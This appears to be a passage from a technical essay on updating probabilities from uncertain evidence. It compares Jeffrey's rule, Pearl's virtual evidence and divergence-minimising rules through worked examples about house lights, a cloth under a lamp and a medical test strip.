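The coarser the partition, the fewer new probabilities the agent has to supply and the more the rule determines. If each of the four worlds is its own cell, rigidity holds trivially, since each world settles every sentence. But the agent must then supply all four new probabilities, and the rule only returns them. Jeffrey describes this as starting over from scratch. A useful partition has to be coarse enough to save work and fine enough for rigidity to hold, and these requirements can conflict.

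### When proportions inside a cell should change

Rigidity is often clearly reasonable. The sound of the recording changes the listener's opinion about who is reading, but not about whether Olivier loved the actress Vivien Leigh or whether Gielgud did. The listener's opinion about whether the reader loved her changes only because the probability that each man is the reader changes.

But suppose the agent glances at the house from the end of the street instead of hearing from a neighbour. The windows look too dim for two lights, which raises the probability of "not both on" to 0.9, but they do not look dark either. Jeffrey's rule, applied to "both on" and "not both on", raises the probability of a dark house from 0.1 to 0.15, but that probability should fall. Rigidity fails because the glimpse is also evidence about which world within "not both on" is actual. The agent should have used a finer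 partition, such as "both on", "exactly one on" and "neither on".

The conditions of observation cause subtler failures. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2009 that rigidity prevents later evidence from discrediting an earlier observation. Suppose an observer gives probability 0.3 to a cloth being green and, independently, 0.1 to the lamp having a green tint. Any cloth looks green under a tinted lamp. Under an ordinary lamp, a green cloth always looks green, and a cloth of another colour does so one time in ten. The cloth looks green to the observer, who should become about 69% sure that it is green after allowing for a possible tint.

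| Cloth and lamp | Prior | Jeffrey's rule on "green" and "not green" | Taking the lamp into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, ordinary lamp | 0.27 | 0.624 | 0.624 |
| Green, tinted lamp | 0.03 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Not green, ordinary lamp | 0.63 | 0.276 | 0.145 |
| Not green, tinted lamp | 0.07 | 0.031 | 0.162 |

The two posteriors give the same probabilities for the colour but differ about the lamp. If the observer then learns that the lamp was tinted, the glimpse turns out to have been uninformative about the colour, so the probability of green should return to 0.3. It does in the last column, but in the column for Jeffrey's rule it stays at 0.69 because the rule preserved the prior independence of colour and lamp.

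*The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* replies that the observer has used the wrong partition. If the cloth is not green, its looking green makes it much more likely that the lamp is tinted, so the cell "not green" must be split according to whether the lamp is tinted. In a realistic case, the cells would also have to cover the state of the observer's eyes and whether the observer is dreaming. This reply saves the rule but weakens one of the main reasons for wanting it. Jeffrey objected that conditioning requires a more detailed observation sentence than anyone can state, and a partition this detailed may be about as hard to state.

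Psychologists have tested whether people's judgments are rigid. In *Updating beliefs in light of uncertain evidence*, Zhao and Osherson (2010) asked participants to estimate probabilities for events in Jeffrey's candlelight story. A second experiment used two new scenarios, one in which rigidity seems justified and one in which it does not. The answers roughly conformed to Jeffrey's principle, and repeating the second experiment with 330 people recruited online gave very similar results. Because the stories come with a natural partition, the experiments are better evidence about how people use a partition than about how they find one.

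People do not always preserve proportions, even when the evidence is certain. Zhao and Osherson (2014), in *Category-based updating*, found that when people learn that one outcome is impossible, they tend to keep the probabilities of salient categories the same. In the house with two lights, someone who thinks mainly in terms of "kitchen on" and "kitchen off" might keep "kitchen on" at 0.7 after ruling out world 11, which would move all of that world's probability to world 10.

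### Whether every change comes from a sentence

Jeffrey held that a rational agent can move from one set of uncertain opinions to another without becoming certain of anything. He called this view radical probabilism. It contradicts the American philosopher C. I. Lewis's 1946 claim that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. Opponents of Jeffrey's view reply that the evidence is always some proposition, even if the agent cannot express it. They point out that Jeffrey himself grants that definite features of the voice justified the listener's change of mind.

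A theorem that Diaconis and Zabell published in 1982 seems to help the opponents. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, restates it. Take any change from B to B′, and ask whether there is a larger space of possibilities that contains some event S, such that every original world has its old probability in the larger space and its new probability conditional on S. Such a space exists if and only if there is a number b, at least 1, for which

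B′(w) ≤ b × B(w) for every world w.

With finitely many worlds, this only means that no world goes from zero to a positive probability.

The construction is short enough to carry out for the lights. The largest factor by which any world's probability grew was 1.5, so let b = 1.5, and let S have probability B′(w) / (1.5 × B(w)) in each world w. This is 1 in worlds 10, 01 and 00, and 1/6 in world 11. The total probability of S is 0.6 + 0.4 / 6 = 2/3, and conditioning on S gives world 11 probability 0.067 / 0.667 = 0.1 and the others 0.45, 0.3 and 0.15, exactly as Jeffrey's rule does. S could be "the neighbour reports that the lights are not both on", if the neighbour always reports this when it is true and does so by mistake one time in six when both lights are on. (In the other direction, conditioning on S can never multiply a world's probability by more than 1 divided by the probability of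 S, so b always exists.)

So a modeller who is free to enlarge the space never needs Jeffrey's rule. But the theorem does not show that the agent conditioned on S, or even could have understood it. The agent may have had no word for S, and no opinion beforehand about how likely S was in each world. The theorem also covers a very wide range of changes, including the one that imaging produces in the running example. It would also cover a change caused by a blow to the head, provided no world's probability rose from zero.

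Huttegger therefore considers all the belief states that the agent might move to. Evidence from a partition could produce these states if and only if the prior is a weighted average of the possible posteriors, which is a general form of the Reflection principle. Suppose the prior probability of "not both on" is 0.6. An agent who might move to either 0.9 or 0.3 meets this condition, because 0.6 is halfway between them and Jeffrey's rule makes the probabilities of the individual worlds average out as well. An agent who will move to either 0.9 or 0.7 does not meet it, because both values are above 0.6. Huttegger takes this as a sign, at least to a first approximation, that no learning supports the change and that it is irrational.

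David Lewis thought that he and Jeffrey were not really in conflict. He took conditioning to be advice for an idealized, superhuman subject who never mistakes the evidence, and Jeffrey's rule to be for fallible people who cannot follow that advice. Timothy Williamson goes further and argues that the lack of any evidence proposition is a serious, perhaps fatal, defect of Jeffrey's rule. Huttegger thinks the theorem softens both criticisms, because an agent who uses Jeffrey's rule and satisfies the averaging condition has an ideal counterpart who conditions. That seems right, but the counterpart is only a mathematical construction, and a person looking at a cloth by candlelight still needs something like Jeffrey's rule in practice.

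### Bets against violations of rigidity

The betting argument for conditioning extends to Jeffrey's rule, which Jeffrey called probability kinematics. Armendt's *Is There a Dutch Book Argument for Probability Kinematics?* (1980) begins with an agent whose announced rule always moves some conditional probability in the same direction. For example, the rule might raise the probability of "the hall light is on" given "not both on" from 0.333 to 0.4, whatever new probability "not both on" receives.

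The bookmaker uses tickets that pay €30 if only the hall light is on and refund their price if both lights are on. Before the evidence arrives, the bookmaker buys one of these tickets from the agent for €10. Afterwards, the agent buys an identical one for €12. If the lights are not both on, the payouts cancel and the agent loses €2. If they are both on, the refunds cancel the trades and the agent breaks even. To profit in that case too, the bookmaker sells the agent another ticket at the start, for €0.60, that pays €1 if the lights are not both on. The agent then loses €1.60 if they are not both on and €0.60 if they are.

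This argument shares the premises of the one for conditioning, including the announced rule. The agent and the bookmaker must also know on which partition the change will occur. And the bookmaker needs to know in advance whether to buy or sell. If the conditional probability sometimes rises and sometimes falls, depending on the new probability of E, Armendt uses bets that depend on that new probability as well. They guarantee a loss only under an independence condition,

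B(A | E and the new probability of E is in X) = B(A | E),

where X contains the new probabilities of E for which the agent's rule lowers the conditional probability of A. (A matching condition covers the cases where it rises.) In other words, once the agent supposes that E is true, information about how strongly it will believe E should make no difference to A. Armendt gives the example of a coin that may be fair. On the supposition that it is fair, the probability of heads on the tenth toss is 1/2, even if the agent also supposes that after nine tosses it will doubt the coin's fairness.

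The condition can fail when A concerns something connected with the agent's future beliefs, as in the tinted lamp example. Given that the cloth is not green, the probability of a tinted lamp is 0.1. Given also that the observer is about to become 69% sure that the cloth is green, it rises to 0.53. So Armendt's argument does not count against an observer who takes the lamp into account and departs from rigidity on the coarse partition. The condition is still needed when the partition has more cells. Armendt notes that the condition becomes stronger as the partition becomes finer, and that the rule is trivial once the partition includes everything.

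Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* reconstructs a 1987 argument by Brian Skyrms that avoids probabilities about future probabilities by adding a second stage. The observer first sees the cloth by candlelight and then in daylight, which settles its colour. The argument for conditioning applies to the second stage, so an observer who learns in daylight that the cloth is green should adopt B′(A | green). If this differs from B(A | green), the bookmaker can trade on A before the candlelight, with a bet that lapses unless the cloth is green, and trade again after the daylight. The observer is then certain to lose the difference if the cloth is green, and nobody gains if it isn't. Skyrms also proved the converse, that an agent who follows Jeffrey's rule is safe from such a loss in this two-stage setting.

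Gallow objects that the conclusion applies only to that setting. The argument assumes that every change the agent might undergo is on the same partition, and it needs a further premise to apply to someone who will never see the cloth in daylight. If the possible changes involve overlapping sentences, Jeffrey's rule itself can lead to a sure loss. Suppose the agent knows that a glimpse will raise the probability of either "the kitchen light is on" from 0.7 to 0.84 or "the hall light is on" from 0.6 to 0.72. Either way, the rule raises the probability of "both lights are on" from 0.4 to 0.48. The bookmaker can buy a €100 ticket on "both lights are on" from the agent for €40 now and sell it back for €48 later.

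Gallow concludes that the betting arguments cannot support conditioning or Jeffrey's rule, because their requirements depend on what else the agent might have learned, whereas both rules use only the prior and the evidence actually received. Huttegger's averaging condition suggests that the example is at fault instead. Since 0.4 is not an average of 0.48 and 0.48, no partition of evidence could lead to just these two posteriors. But this defence also depends on what else might have happened, so accepting it means accepting much of Gallow's point.

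An accuracy argument can't straightforwardly replace the betting argument. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, show that Jeffrey's rule violates their norm of minimizing inaccuracy unless one assumes rigidity. Without rigidity, their norm requires the change in each cell's probability to be split equally among its worlds, which gives 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in the running example. The accuracy argument, like the betting argument, therefore needs a separate defence of rigidity.

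### Where the new numbers come from

Even when rigidity holds, an agent must get the new probabilities from somewhere. Huttegger, borrowing a term from Skyrms, calls this step a black box. If the rule accepted any numbers, someone could look at tea leaves, become confident that the stock market will crash, and then revise all their other probabilities to match without error. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* uses this case to argue that there must be norms for the inputs too, and examines what they could be.

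The probability a sentence receives after an experience should depend on its probability beforehand. The simplest proposal ignores this and assigns fixed new probabilities to each kind of experience, so that seeing a cloth look green in poor light always sets the probability that it is green to 70%. An observer who is already 95% sure that the cloth is green has no reason to drop to 70% after such a glimpse.

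Ignoring this can lead an agent who uses the rule to become nearly certain of a false hypothesis, and Trpin (2019) shows in *Jeffrey Conditionalization* that one can foresee this outcome in some series of uncertain observations. Suppose a biologist thinks a sample is equally likely to be strain A, where 70% of the parts contain some marker, or strain B, where 95% do. She inspects one part after another, and each time becomes 70% sure that the marker is there. The first inspection raises the probability of strain A from 0.5 to 0.554, because 0.7 is lower than the 0.825 probability she gave the marker beforehand. Each further inspection raises the probability of strain A again, and it approaches 1 even if the sample is strain B and the biologist merely has poor eyesight.

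Hartry Field proposed in 1978 that an experience should instead determine the factor by which the odds change, which is close to treating it as virtual evidence. Daniel Garber objected that looking again would then count as new evidence. If one glimpse raises the probability of "green" from 0.2 to 0.4, an identical second glimpse would raise it to 0.64 and a third to 0.83, although someone who keeps staring at the same cloth in the same light learns hardly anything more.

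Garber's case is also a problem for any function that takes only a prior and an experience and returns a posterior. After the first glimpse, the observer gives "green" probability 0.4, and the second glimpse should leave this roughly unchanged. Someone else might have started at 0.4 for unrelated reasons, and the same glimpse should change that person's probability. Since both people give "green" the same probability, the function needs some other difference between their priors. Their memories might provide one, but only if their belief states describe the earlier glimpse in detail, which requires the observation sentences that Jeffrey said people lack.

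Background beliefs raise a similar difficulty. The glimpse supports "green" if the observer thinks the light is white, but may count against it if the observer thinks the light is coloured. The natural explanation, that a green cloth would probably produce such a glimpse in white light but not in coloured light, is unavailable to an observer with no sentence that describes the glimpse, who cannot have had a probability for it under either condition. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* says that these arguments are not conclusive, but that the problem plausibly has no solution as long as beliefs concern only ordinary facts about the world. If so, the user of Jeffrey's rule must first judge how probable each colour now is, taking into account the lighting, earlier glimpses and everything else.

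## Two readings of uncertain evidence, and whether order matters

Someone reads a test strip in poor light and is 80% sure that it is positive. To use Jeffrey's rule, the person must mean that "the strip is positive" now has probability 0.8, after taking everything into account, including how rare positive results are. But people also use such numbers to describe only what they saw. The 80% might then mean that a positive strip is four times as likely as a negative one to look like this in that light. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence, and the person still has to combine it with their earlier beliefs. The computer scientist Judea Pearl published a rule for doing so in 1988.

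### Virtual evidence

Pearl's rule starts from a partition and a likelihood λ<sub>i</sub> for each cell E<sub>i</sub>, which is the probability of the signal if that cell is true. The new probability of a world w in cell E<sub>i</sub> is

B′(w) = λ<sub>i</sub> × B(w) / (λ<sub>1</sub> × B(E<sub>1</sub>) + … + λ<sub>n</sub> × B(E<sub>n</sub>)).

Multiplying all the likelihoods by the same number doesn't change the revised distribution, so the agent needs to supply only their ratios. Evidence given this way is called virtual evidence. With two cells, E and "not E", the rule multiplies the odds of E by the ratio of the two likelihoods.

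The rule amounts to conditioning on a sentence S, "the signal arrived", that the agent never has to state. Pearl added S to the model as an extra variable whose probability depends only on which cell is true. Worlds in the same cell therefore keep their relative probabilities, so rigidity holds, as it does under Jeffrey's rule.

This makes it easy to translate between the rules. An agent who has new probabilities for the cells can set the likelihoods to λ<sub>i</sub> = B′(E<sub>i</sub>) / B(E<sub>i</sub>). Multiplying each B(E<sub>i</sub>) by λ<sub>i</sub> and rescaling gives the new probabilities used in Jeffrey's rule. In the house with two lights, raising "the lights are not both on" from 0.6 to 0.9 is equivalent to virtual evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 to 0.1/0.4, or 6:1. If the agent's "90%" instead means that the neighbour's report was nine times as likely if the sentence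 is true as if it is false, the odds rise from 1.5 to 13.5 and the probability rises to 0.931. Worlds 11, 10, 01 and 00 then get 0.069, 0.466, 0.310 and 0.155.

### A test read in poor light

The difference can be much larger. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) considers a disease that 1% of people have. The test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it, and the person reading the test strip is 80% sure that it is positive.

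Before the glimpse, the probability of a positive strip is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0585. The disease has probability 0.009 / 0.0585, or 15.4%, given a positive strip, and 0.001 / 0.9415, or about 0.1%, given a negative one. Jeffrey's rule weights these two figures by 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 12.3%. Pearl's rule, with likelihoods 0.8 and 0.2, gives

(0.8 × 0.009 + 0.2 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.0585 + 0.2 × 0.9415) = 0.0074 / 0.2351,

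or 3.1%.

| World | Prior | Jeffrey's rule | Pearl's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, positive strip | 0.0090 | 0.1231 | 0.0306 |
| Disease, negative strip | 0.0010 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 |
| No disease, positive strip | 0.0495 | 0.6769 | 0.1684 |
| No disease, negative strip | 0.9405 | 0.1998 | 0.8001 |

Both rules keep the 15.4% and the 0.1%, so their results differ only because they give a positive strip different probabilities. Jeffrey's rule sets this probability to 80%, while Pearl's rule gives 19.9%, because the odds of a positive strip were about 1 to 16 beforehand and a 4:1 signal raises them to about 1 to 4. For Pearl's rule to give 80%, the signal would have to be about 64:1.

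Pearl's rule sometimes gives a higher answer than Jeffrey's. In *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative*, Di Lavore, Román and Széles (2025) use the example of an illness that a third of people have, with a test that is positive for 75% of the ill and 50% of the healthy. If the result is unclear and the confidence in a positive is 75%, the probability of illness is 5/13, or 38.5%, by Pearl's rule and 13/35, or 37.1%, by Jeffrey's. A positive result was already more likely than not, so Pearl's rule, which treats the 75% as 3:1 evidence, raises the probability of a positive to 81%, while Jeffrey's sets it to 75%.

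Di Lavore and colleagues trace the disagreement to when each rule normalizes, that is, rescales probabilities to sum to 1. Pearl's rule weights every combination of illness and result and normalizes once at the end. Jeffrey's rule normalizes separately for the positive and the negative result, then averages the two answers. In the Monty Hall problem, normalizing early in a similar way gives each remaining door probability 1/2, which they interpret as the answer when someone forces the host to open a particular door.

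Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński (2025), in *Partial Markov Categories*, define both updates in an algebra of probabilistic processes in which the user must state the whole model. They attribute many apparent paradoxes of probability to notation that leaves the model implicit. The phrase "80% sure" also leaves the model implicit.

### Whether the number already includes the prior

*Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) criticizes earlier comparisons of the rules for seldom taking a position on when each is appropriate. The most useful guide is the contrast Chan and Darwiche (2003) drew in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence* and later work. Under Jeffrey's rule, the user specifies the beliefs that result from accepting the evidence, which depend on both the strength of the evidence and the earlier beliefs, whereas under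 Pearl's rule the user specifies only the strength.

So it matters how the reader arrived at 80%. A camera that misreads one strip in five, whether positive or negative, supplies likelihoods. An experienced nurse who is 80% sure after allowing for the rarity of positive results supplies a new probability. A multi-agent system that Jacobs also mentions needs Jeffrey's rule, because its designers wanted each agent to replace its belief about a shared variable with the belief of the agent reporting on it.

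Either number can give a wrong answer when used in the wrong rule. Suppose the reader has not seen the strip and reports the prior probability of a positive result, 5.85%. Jeffrey's rule correctly leaves the probability of disease at 1%. Pearl's rule, with likelihoods 0.0585 and 0.9415, counts the prior twice and lowers the probability of disease to 0.16%. Suppose instead that the reader looks but sees only a blur, which is equally likely whether the strip is positive or negative. Pearl's rule leaves the probability of disease at 1%, while Jeffrey's rule, with 50% as the new probability of a positive strip, raises it to 7.7%.

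Spyra (2026), in *Evidence or Marginal?*, finds the same reversal in artificial neurons that store a joint probability density for their inputs and output. In a small example with two inputs, when the belief about the inputs came from separate noisy observations and did not yet include the prior, treating it as virtual evidence gave a median error of 0.008, against 0.028 for Jeffrey's rule. When the belief was already a posterior, the median error was 0.034 for virtual evidence and 0.008 for Jeffrey's rule. The contrast disappeared in some larger models too simple to represent how the output depends on the inputs, but it is strong evidence that neither rule merely approximates the other.

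### How much the evidence changes

Chan and Darwiche also ask how far a revision can move an agent's beliefs. Their distance between a prior and a posterior compares the world whose probability grew by the largest factor with the one whose probability grew by the smallest:

D(B, B′) = ln max<sub>w</sub> (B′(w) / B(w)) − ln min<sub>w</sub> (B′(w) / B(w)).

No sentence's odds, conditional or unconditional, can change by a factor of more than e<sup>D</sup>. Under either rule, e<sup>D</sup> is the largest likelihood divided by the smallest, using the translated likelihoods for Jeffrey's rule. In the medical example, someone using Pearl's rule knows without calculating anything that a 4:1 signal can multiply the odds of the disease by at most 4 (the actual factor is 3.2). Someone using Jeffrey's rule gets a bound of 64 and an actual factor of 13.9, but needs the prior probability of a positive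 strip to calculate the bound. The distance D is infinite whenever ordinary conditioning rules out a possible world, so the bound is useful only for uncertain evidence.

*Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong* (Jacobs, 2021) compares the rules by what each one improves. If the same patient takes a second test and someone reads it in the same light, the probability that the second strip will look positive is 0.246 after an update by Pearl's rule, up from 0.235 before the first glimpse. Jacobs calls this probability, which is an average likelihood, the validity of the evidence, and proves that Pearl's rule never lowers it. The increase equals the variance of the likelihood under the prior divided by its mean, and a variance cannot be negative.

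Under Jeffrey's rule, the evidence is a distribution, 80% positive and 20% negative, and the agent predicts a distribution for the second strip. The update raises the predicted probability of a positive from 5.85% to 15.5%. Jacobs proves that the update never increases the Kullback–Leibler divergence between evidence and prediction, which here falls from 1.78 to 1.03.

In this example Pearl's rule also lowers the divergence and Jeffrey's also raises the validity. But Jacobs constructs a case with two hypotheses and three outcomes in which Pearl's rule raises the divergence from 0.238 to 0.240 and Jeffrey's lowers the validity from 0.3107 to 0.3102. The guarantee for Jeffrey's rule also depends on the distance measure, since under total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) both rules can move the prediction further from the evidence. These theorems are not much help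 in choosing a rule, because computing validity requires likelihoods and computing divergence requires a distribution, so the user must already have decided which of the two "80%" expresses.

### Reversing the order

Suppose the agent in the house with two lights sets "not both on" to 0.7 after one report and to 0.4 after another. Under Jeffrey's rule, the final probability is 0.4, or 0.7 if the reports come in the reverse order, because each new value replaces the previous one.

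Order does not matter if the evidence is instead read as likelihood ratios, which multiply the odds. Starting from 0.6, a move to 0.7 multiplies the odds by 14/9, and a move to 0.4 multiplies them by 4/9. Applying both factors to the prior odds of 3:2 gives 28:27 in either order, a probability of 0.509.

Under Jeffrey's rule, the order of inputs on different sentences can also affect the result. If the agent sets the probability of "the kitchen light is on" to 0.5 and then sets that of "the hall light is on" to 0.5, the second update changes the kitchen probability to 0.512. In the reverse order, the kitchen probability ends at 0.5 and the hall probability at 0.521. The order would not matter if the agent had considered the two lights independent.

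Whether this sensitivity to order is a fault depends again on what the numbers mean. Liu, Sekatski and Scarani (2026), in *Quantum Belief Characterization*, explain the sensitivity by saying that soft evidence is not objective data and has meaning only relative to the agent's current belief. If 0.4 is the agent's considered opinion after hearing both reports, it should stand. Jacobs suggests that sensitivity to order may suit models of human thought, since hearing that Alice is pregnant and then that Bob is visiting her brings to mind a different picture than hearing the same news in reverse order.

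Still, two reports seem to contain the same total information whichever comes first. The philosopher Marc Lange replies in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective by Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?* (2000) that reversing the order of the numbers does not reverse the order of the experiences. An experience that takes the agent from 0.6 to 0.7 multiplies the odds by 1.56, while one that takes the agent from 0.4 to 0.7 multiplies them by 3.5, so they are different experiences even though both end at 0.7. This seems right, but it means that the agent's new probability of 0.7 is not enough to specify what the agent learned.

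### Field's factors and Wagner's theorem

In Field's proposal, each experience supplies a number α, and

B′(E) = B(E) × e<sup>α</sup> / (B(E) × e<sup>α</sup> + B(not E) × e<sup>−α</sup>).

The update multiplies the odds of E by e<sup>2α</sup>, so a positive α supports E, a negative one counts against it, and zero has no effect. This is equivalent to virtual evidence, and the order of such inputs does not affect the final distribution.

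Carl Wagner proved in 2002 that, under fairly mild conditions, Jeffrey updates commute only if each experience changes the odds by the same factor in both orders. The lights show why. Let one experience bear on the kitchen light and another on the hall light. Worlds 11 and 01 agree about the hall, so the hall experience multiplies both by the same number and cannot change their ratio. Their final ratio therefore depends only on the prior and the kitchen factor. If both orders lead to the same posterior, the kitchen factor must have been the same both times. (The argument needs worlds that differ on one sentence and agree on the other, so it does not apply when both experiences concern the same sentence.)

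A similar requirement bears on how to use other people's opinions. In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Jeffrey Pooling*, a reader who gives a sentence 40% finds that a newspaper columnist gives it 80%. Splitting the difference would give 60%. But the reader will also read another column, and the order of reading should not affect the reader's final opinions. Given some neutral assumptions, this requirement leaves only multiplicative pooling:

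0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.73.

This treats the columnist's 80% as a 4:1 signal. It would be a poor policy if both people had based their opinions on the same poll, because the poll would then count twice.

Garber objected to Field that repeated looks would count as new evidence, which is the same kind of double counting. In the medical example, three looks, each with a factor of 4:1, would multiply to 64:1 and raise the probability of a positive strip from 5.85% to 80%, an increase that only independent readings could justify.

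Virtual evidence can handle this if the likelihoods for the second look are conditional on the first. If the strip was bound to look the same again whatever the result, the second look has a likelihood ratio of 1:1 and changes nothing. But the same experience then has a strength of 4:1 the first time and 1:1 the second, so the experience alone does not determine Field's α.

### Weisberg's dilemma

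How strongly an experience supports a claim also depends on background beliefs. Suppose the cloth in the tinted-lamp example looks green. An observer who is sure that the lamp is ordinary should multiply the odds that the cloth is green by 10. One who assigns probability 0.1 to a tint should multiply them by 5.3, and one who is sure of a tint should leave them unchanged. Philosophers call this dependence holism.

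Weisberg argued that Jeffrey's rule cannot respect both holism and commutativity. Suppose the observer glimpses the cloth and also learns that the lamp is tinted. If the news about the lamp comes first, the glimpse has a factor of 1 and "green" stays at 0.3, but if the glimpse comes first, it has a factor of 5.3 and "green" ends at 0.69. By Wagner's theorem, the two orders can agree only if the glimpse has the same factor in both. But an observer who used 5.3 in both orders would become 69% sure that the cloth is green because it looked green under a lamp that makes everything look green.

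Lange's reply is less convincing here than it was for the bare numbers. The cloth looks exactly the same in both orders, so it is hard to argue that the observer has had two different experiences.

Yablo's *Fine-Grained Evidence* (2026) proposes a rule, active conditioning, that gives up rigidity. Under this rule, learning can change both the probability of E and the probabilities, given E, of the different ways E might be true. In the cloth example, this would allow the glimpse to make "not green" less likely while making a tinted lamp more likely given that the cloth is not green. The drawback is that two sentences true in exactly the same worlds may require different revisions.

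One can also keep rigidity and split the cell "not green" by whether the lamp is tinted, which is easy to do with virtual evidence. The likelihood of a green look is 0.1 if the cloth is not green and the lamp is ordinary, and 1 otherwise. These likelihoods do not depend on how probable the observer thinks a tint is, so updating on the glimpse commutes with updating on news about the lamp. The probability of "green" ends at 0.3 in either order, and the glimpse still raises it more when the observer trusts the lamp.

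This is the best answer to the dilemma when the likelihoods are available, but an observer who cannot describe how something looked, like the one in Jeffrey's candlelight example, does not have them.

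## Choosing the nearest distribution

Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's rule both take evidence about the cells of a partition, but some information does not have that form. A neighbour might say that if the kitchen light is on, the hall light probably is too. This gives neither a new probability nor a likelihood for either light. A more general approach is to treat whatever the agent learns as a constraint on the posterior. Many distributions may satisfy the constraint, and the agent adopts the one nearest to the prior.

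In the house with two lights, "the lights are not both on" becomes the constraint B′(not both on) = 1. A report the agent only partly trusts may become B′(not both on) = 0.9, and the neighbour's conditional may become B′(hall on | kitchen on) = 0.9. The agent then needs a measure of nearness.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The best-known measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy or cross-entropy in this literature. For a posterior B′ and a prior B, it is

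KL(B′, B) = Σ<sub>w</sub> B′(w) × ln(B′(w) / B(w)),

where Σ<sub>w</sub> means the sum over all worlds. A world with posterior probability zero adds nothing to the sum. The divergence is infinite if the posterior gives positive probability to a world that had none.

The divergence is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only when x = 1. Setting x = B(w) / B′(w) in every world where B′(w) is positive shows that −KL(B′, B) is at most the sum of B(w) − B′(w) over those worlds, which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

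The proof that Jeffrey's rule minimises this divergence uses a property called the chain rule. For a world w in cell E<sub>i</sub> of a partition, B′(w) = B′(E<sub>i</sub>) × B′(w | E<sub>i</sub>), and the same holds for B. The logarithm of the ratio therefore splits into two terms, and adding up over all worlds gives

KL(B′, B) = Σ<sub>i</sub> B′(E<sub>i</sub>) × ln(B′(E<sub>i</sub>) / B(E<sub>i</sub>)) + Σ<sub>i</sub> B′(E<sub>i</sub>) × KL(B′( · | E<sub>i</sub>), B( · | E<sub>i</sub>)).

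The sum on the left measures how far the probabilities of the cells have moved, and the sum on the right measures the change inside the cells. If the constraint gives every cell a new probability, the left-hand sum is the same for all admissible posteriors. The right-hand sum is smallest, at zero, when the proportions inside each cell stay the same. Keeping these proportions fixed is called rigidity, so Jeffrey's rule gives the nearest distribution. If the constraint is that A has probability 1, the left-hand sum is ln(1 / B(A)), and conditioning on A gives the nearest distribution.

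When the agent raises the probability of "not both on" from 0.6 to 0.9, the posterior from Jeffrey's rule has a divergence of 0.226 from the prior, and every other posterior that satisfies the constraint diverges more. But rigidity is wrong if the evidence also bears on the worlds inside a cell, as the glimpse of the dim windows did. The constraint then leaves out part of the evidence, so the nearest distribution is wrong too.

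### Which distribution comes first

Minimising KL(B′, B) here means varying the posterior B′ while the prior B stays fixed. This divergence averages log(B′/B) using the new probabilities, while the reversed divergence, KL(B, B′), averages log(B/B′) using the old ones. The chain rule holds for both, so minimising the reversed divergence also leads to Jeffrey's rule.

Learning "not both on" with certainty requires a posterior that gives world 11 probability zero. Every such posterior is infinitely far from the prior in the reversed direction, because the sum contains 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0). So none is nearest, and conditioning appears only in the limit as the new probability of "not both on" approaches 1.

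Many other measures also lead to Jeffrey's rule. Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, prove this for the f-divergences, which have the form

Σ<sub>w</sub> B(w) × f(B′(w) / B(w)),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice f(x) = x ln x gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(x) = −ln x gives the reversed one. Because f is convex, spreading a cell's new probability in different proportions from before can only raise the sum. The distance of Chan and Darwiche is not an f-divergence, but with a partition of two cells it too is smallest under Jeffrey's rule. So anyone who wants to use the Kullback–Leibler divergence in particular needs a further reason.

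*A Logic for Default Reasoning About Probabilities* (2013) restates a theorem by Shore and Johnson about agents that always pick the distribution that minimises some function. If the resulting rule satisfies five axioms about updating, the function must be equivalent to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, consider such axioms plausible but not compelling.

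### Nearness to the evidence

Some recent results also connect Jeffrey's rule to minimizing a divergence, but they compare different distributions. *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (2023) considers repeated draws. In the medical example, where 1% of people have the disease, suppose five people are tested and exactly four strips are positive. Conditioning on these results gives a probability for each possible number of ill people among the five. Among the distributions predicted by applying a single rate of illness to five independent people, the closest to this one has a rate of 12.3%. Jeffrey's rule gives the same probability of illness for one strip that is 80% likely to be positive. Here the distribution that varies is the second argument of the divergence.

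In *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*, Pinzón and Palamidessi (2025) give a short proof of Jacobs's theorem that Jeffrey's rule never moves predictions further from the evidence. They first show that the fall in divergence equals the rise in the average log-likelihood of the observations, then split this rise into two parts. One is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, so it cannot be negative, and the other is largest exactly when the new distribution is Jeffrey's posterior.

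Despite the paper's title, the theorem shows only that a single update does not increase this divergence. Minimising it requires repeating the update, which is a case of the expectation–maximization algorithm from statistics. In the medical example, the probability of disease rises from 1% to 12.3%, then to 57.6%, and approaches 88.2%, where the predicted share of positive strips is exactly 80%. Repeating the update is sensible if 80% of a large number of strips were positive and the aim is to estimate how many people in that group are ill, but it makes no sense for one patient whose strip someone read in poor light.

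### The Leitgeb–Pettigrew rule

Squared error is not an f-divergence, and it leads to a different rule. If the evidence gives each cell E<sub>i</sub> a new probability, Leitgeb and Pettigrew tell the agent to add the same amount d<sub>i</sub> to every world in the cell:

B′(w) = B(w) + d<sub>i</sub>, or 0 if that would be negative.

The agent chooses d<sub>i</sub> so that the probabilities of the worlds in the cell add up to the cell's new probability. If no world reaches zero, d<sub>i</sub> is the change in the cell's probability divided by the number of worlds in the cell. When "not both on" rises from 0.6 to 0.9, its three worlds gain 0.1 each.

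| | Prior | Jeffrey's rule | Leitgeb–Pettigrew rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (both on) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 (kitchen only) | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| 01 (hall only) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
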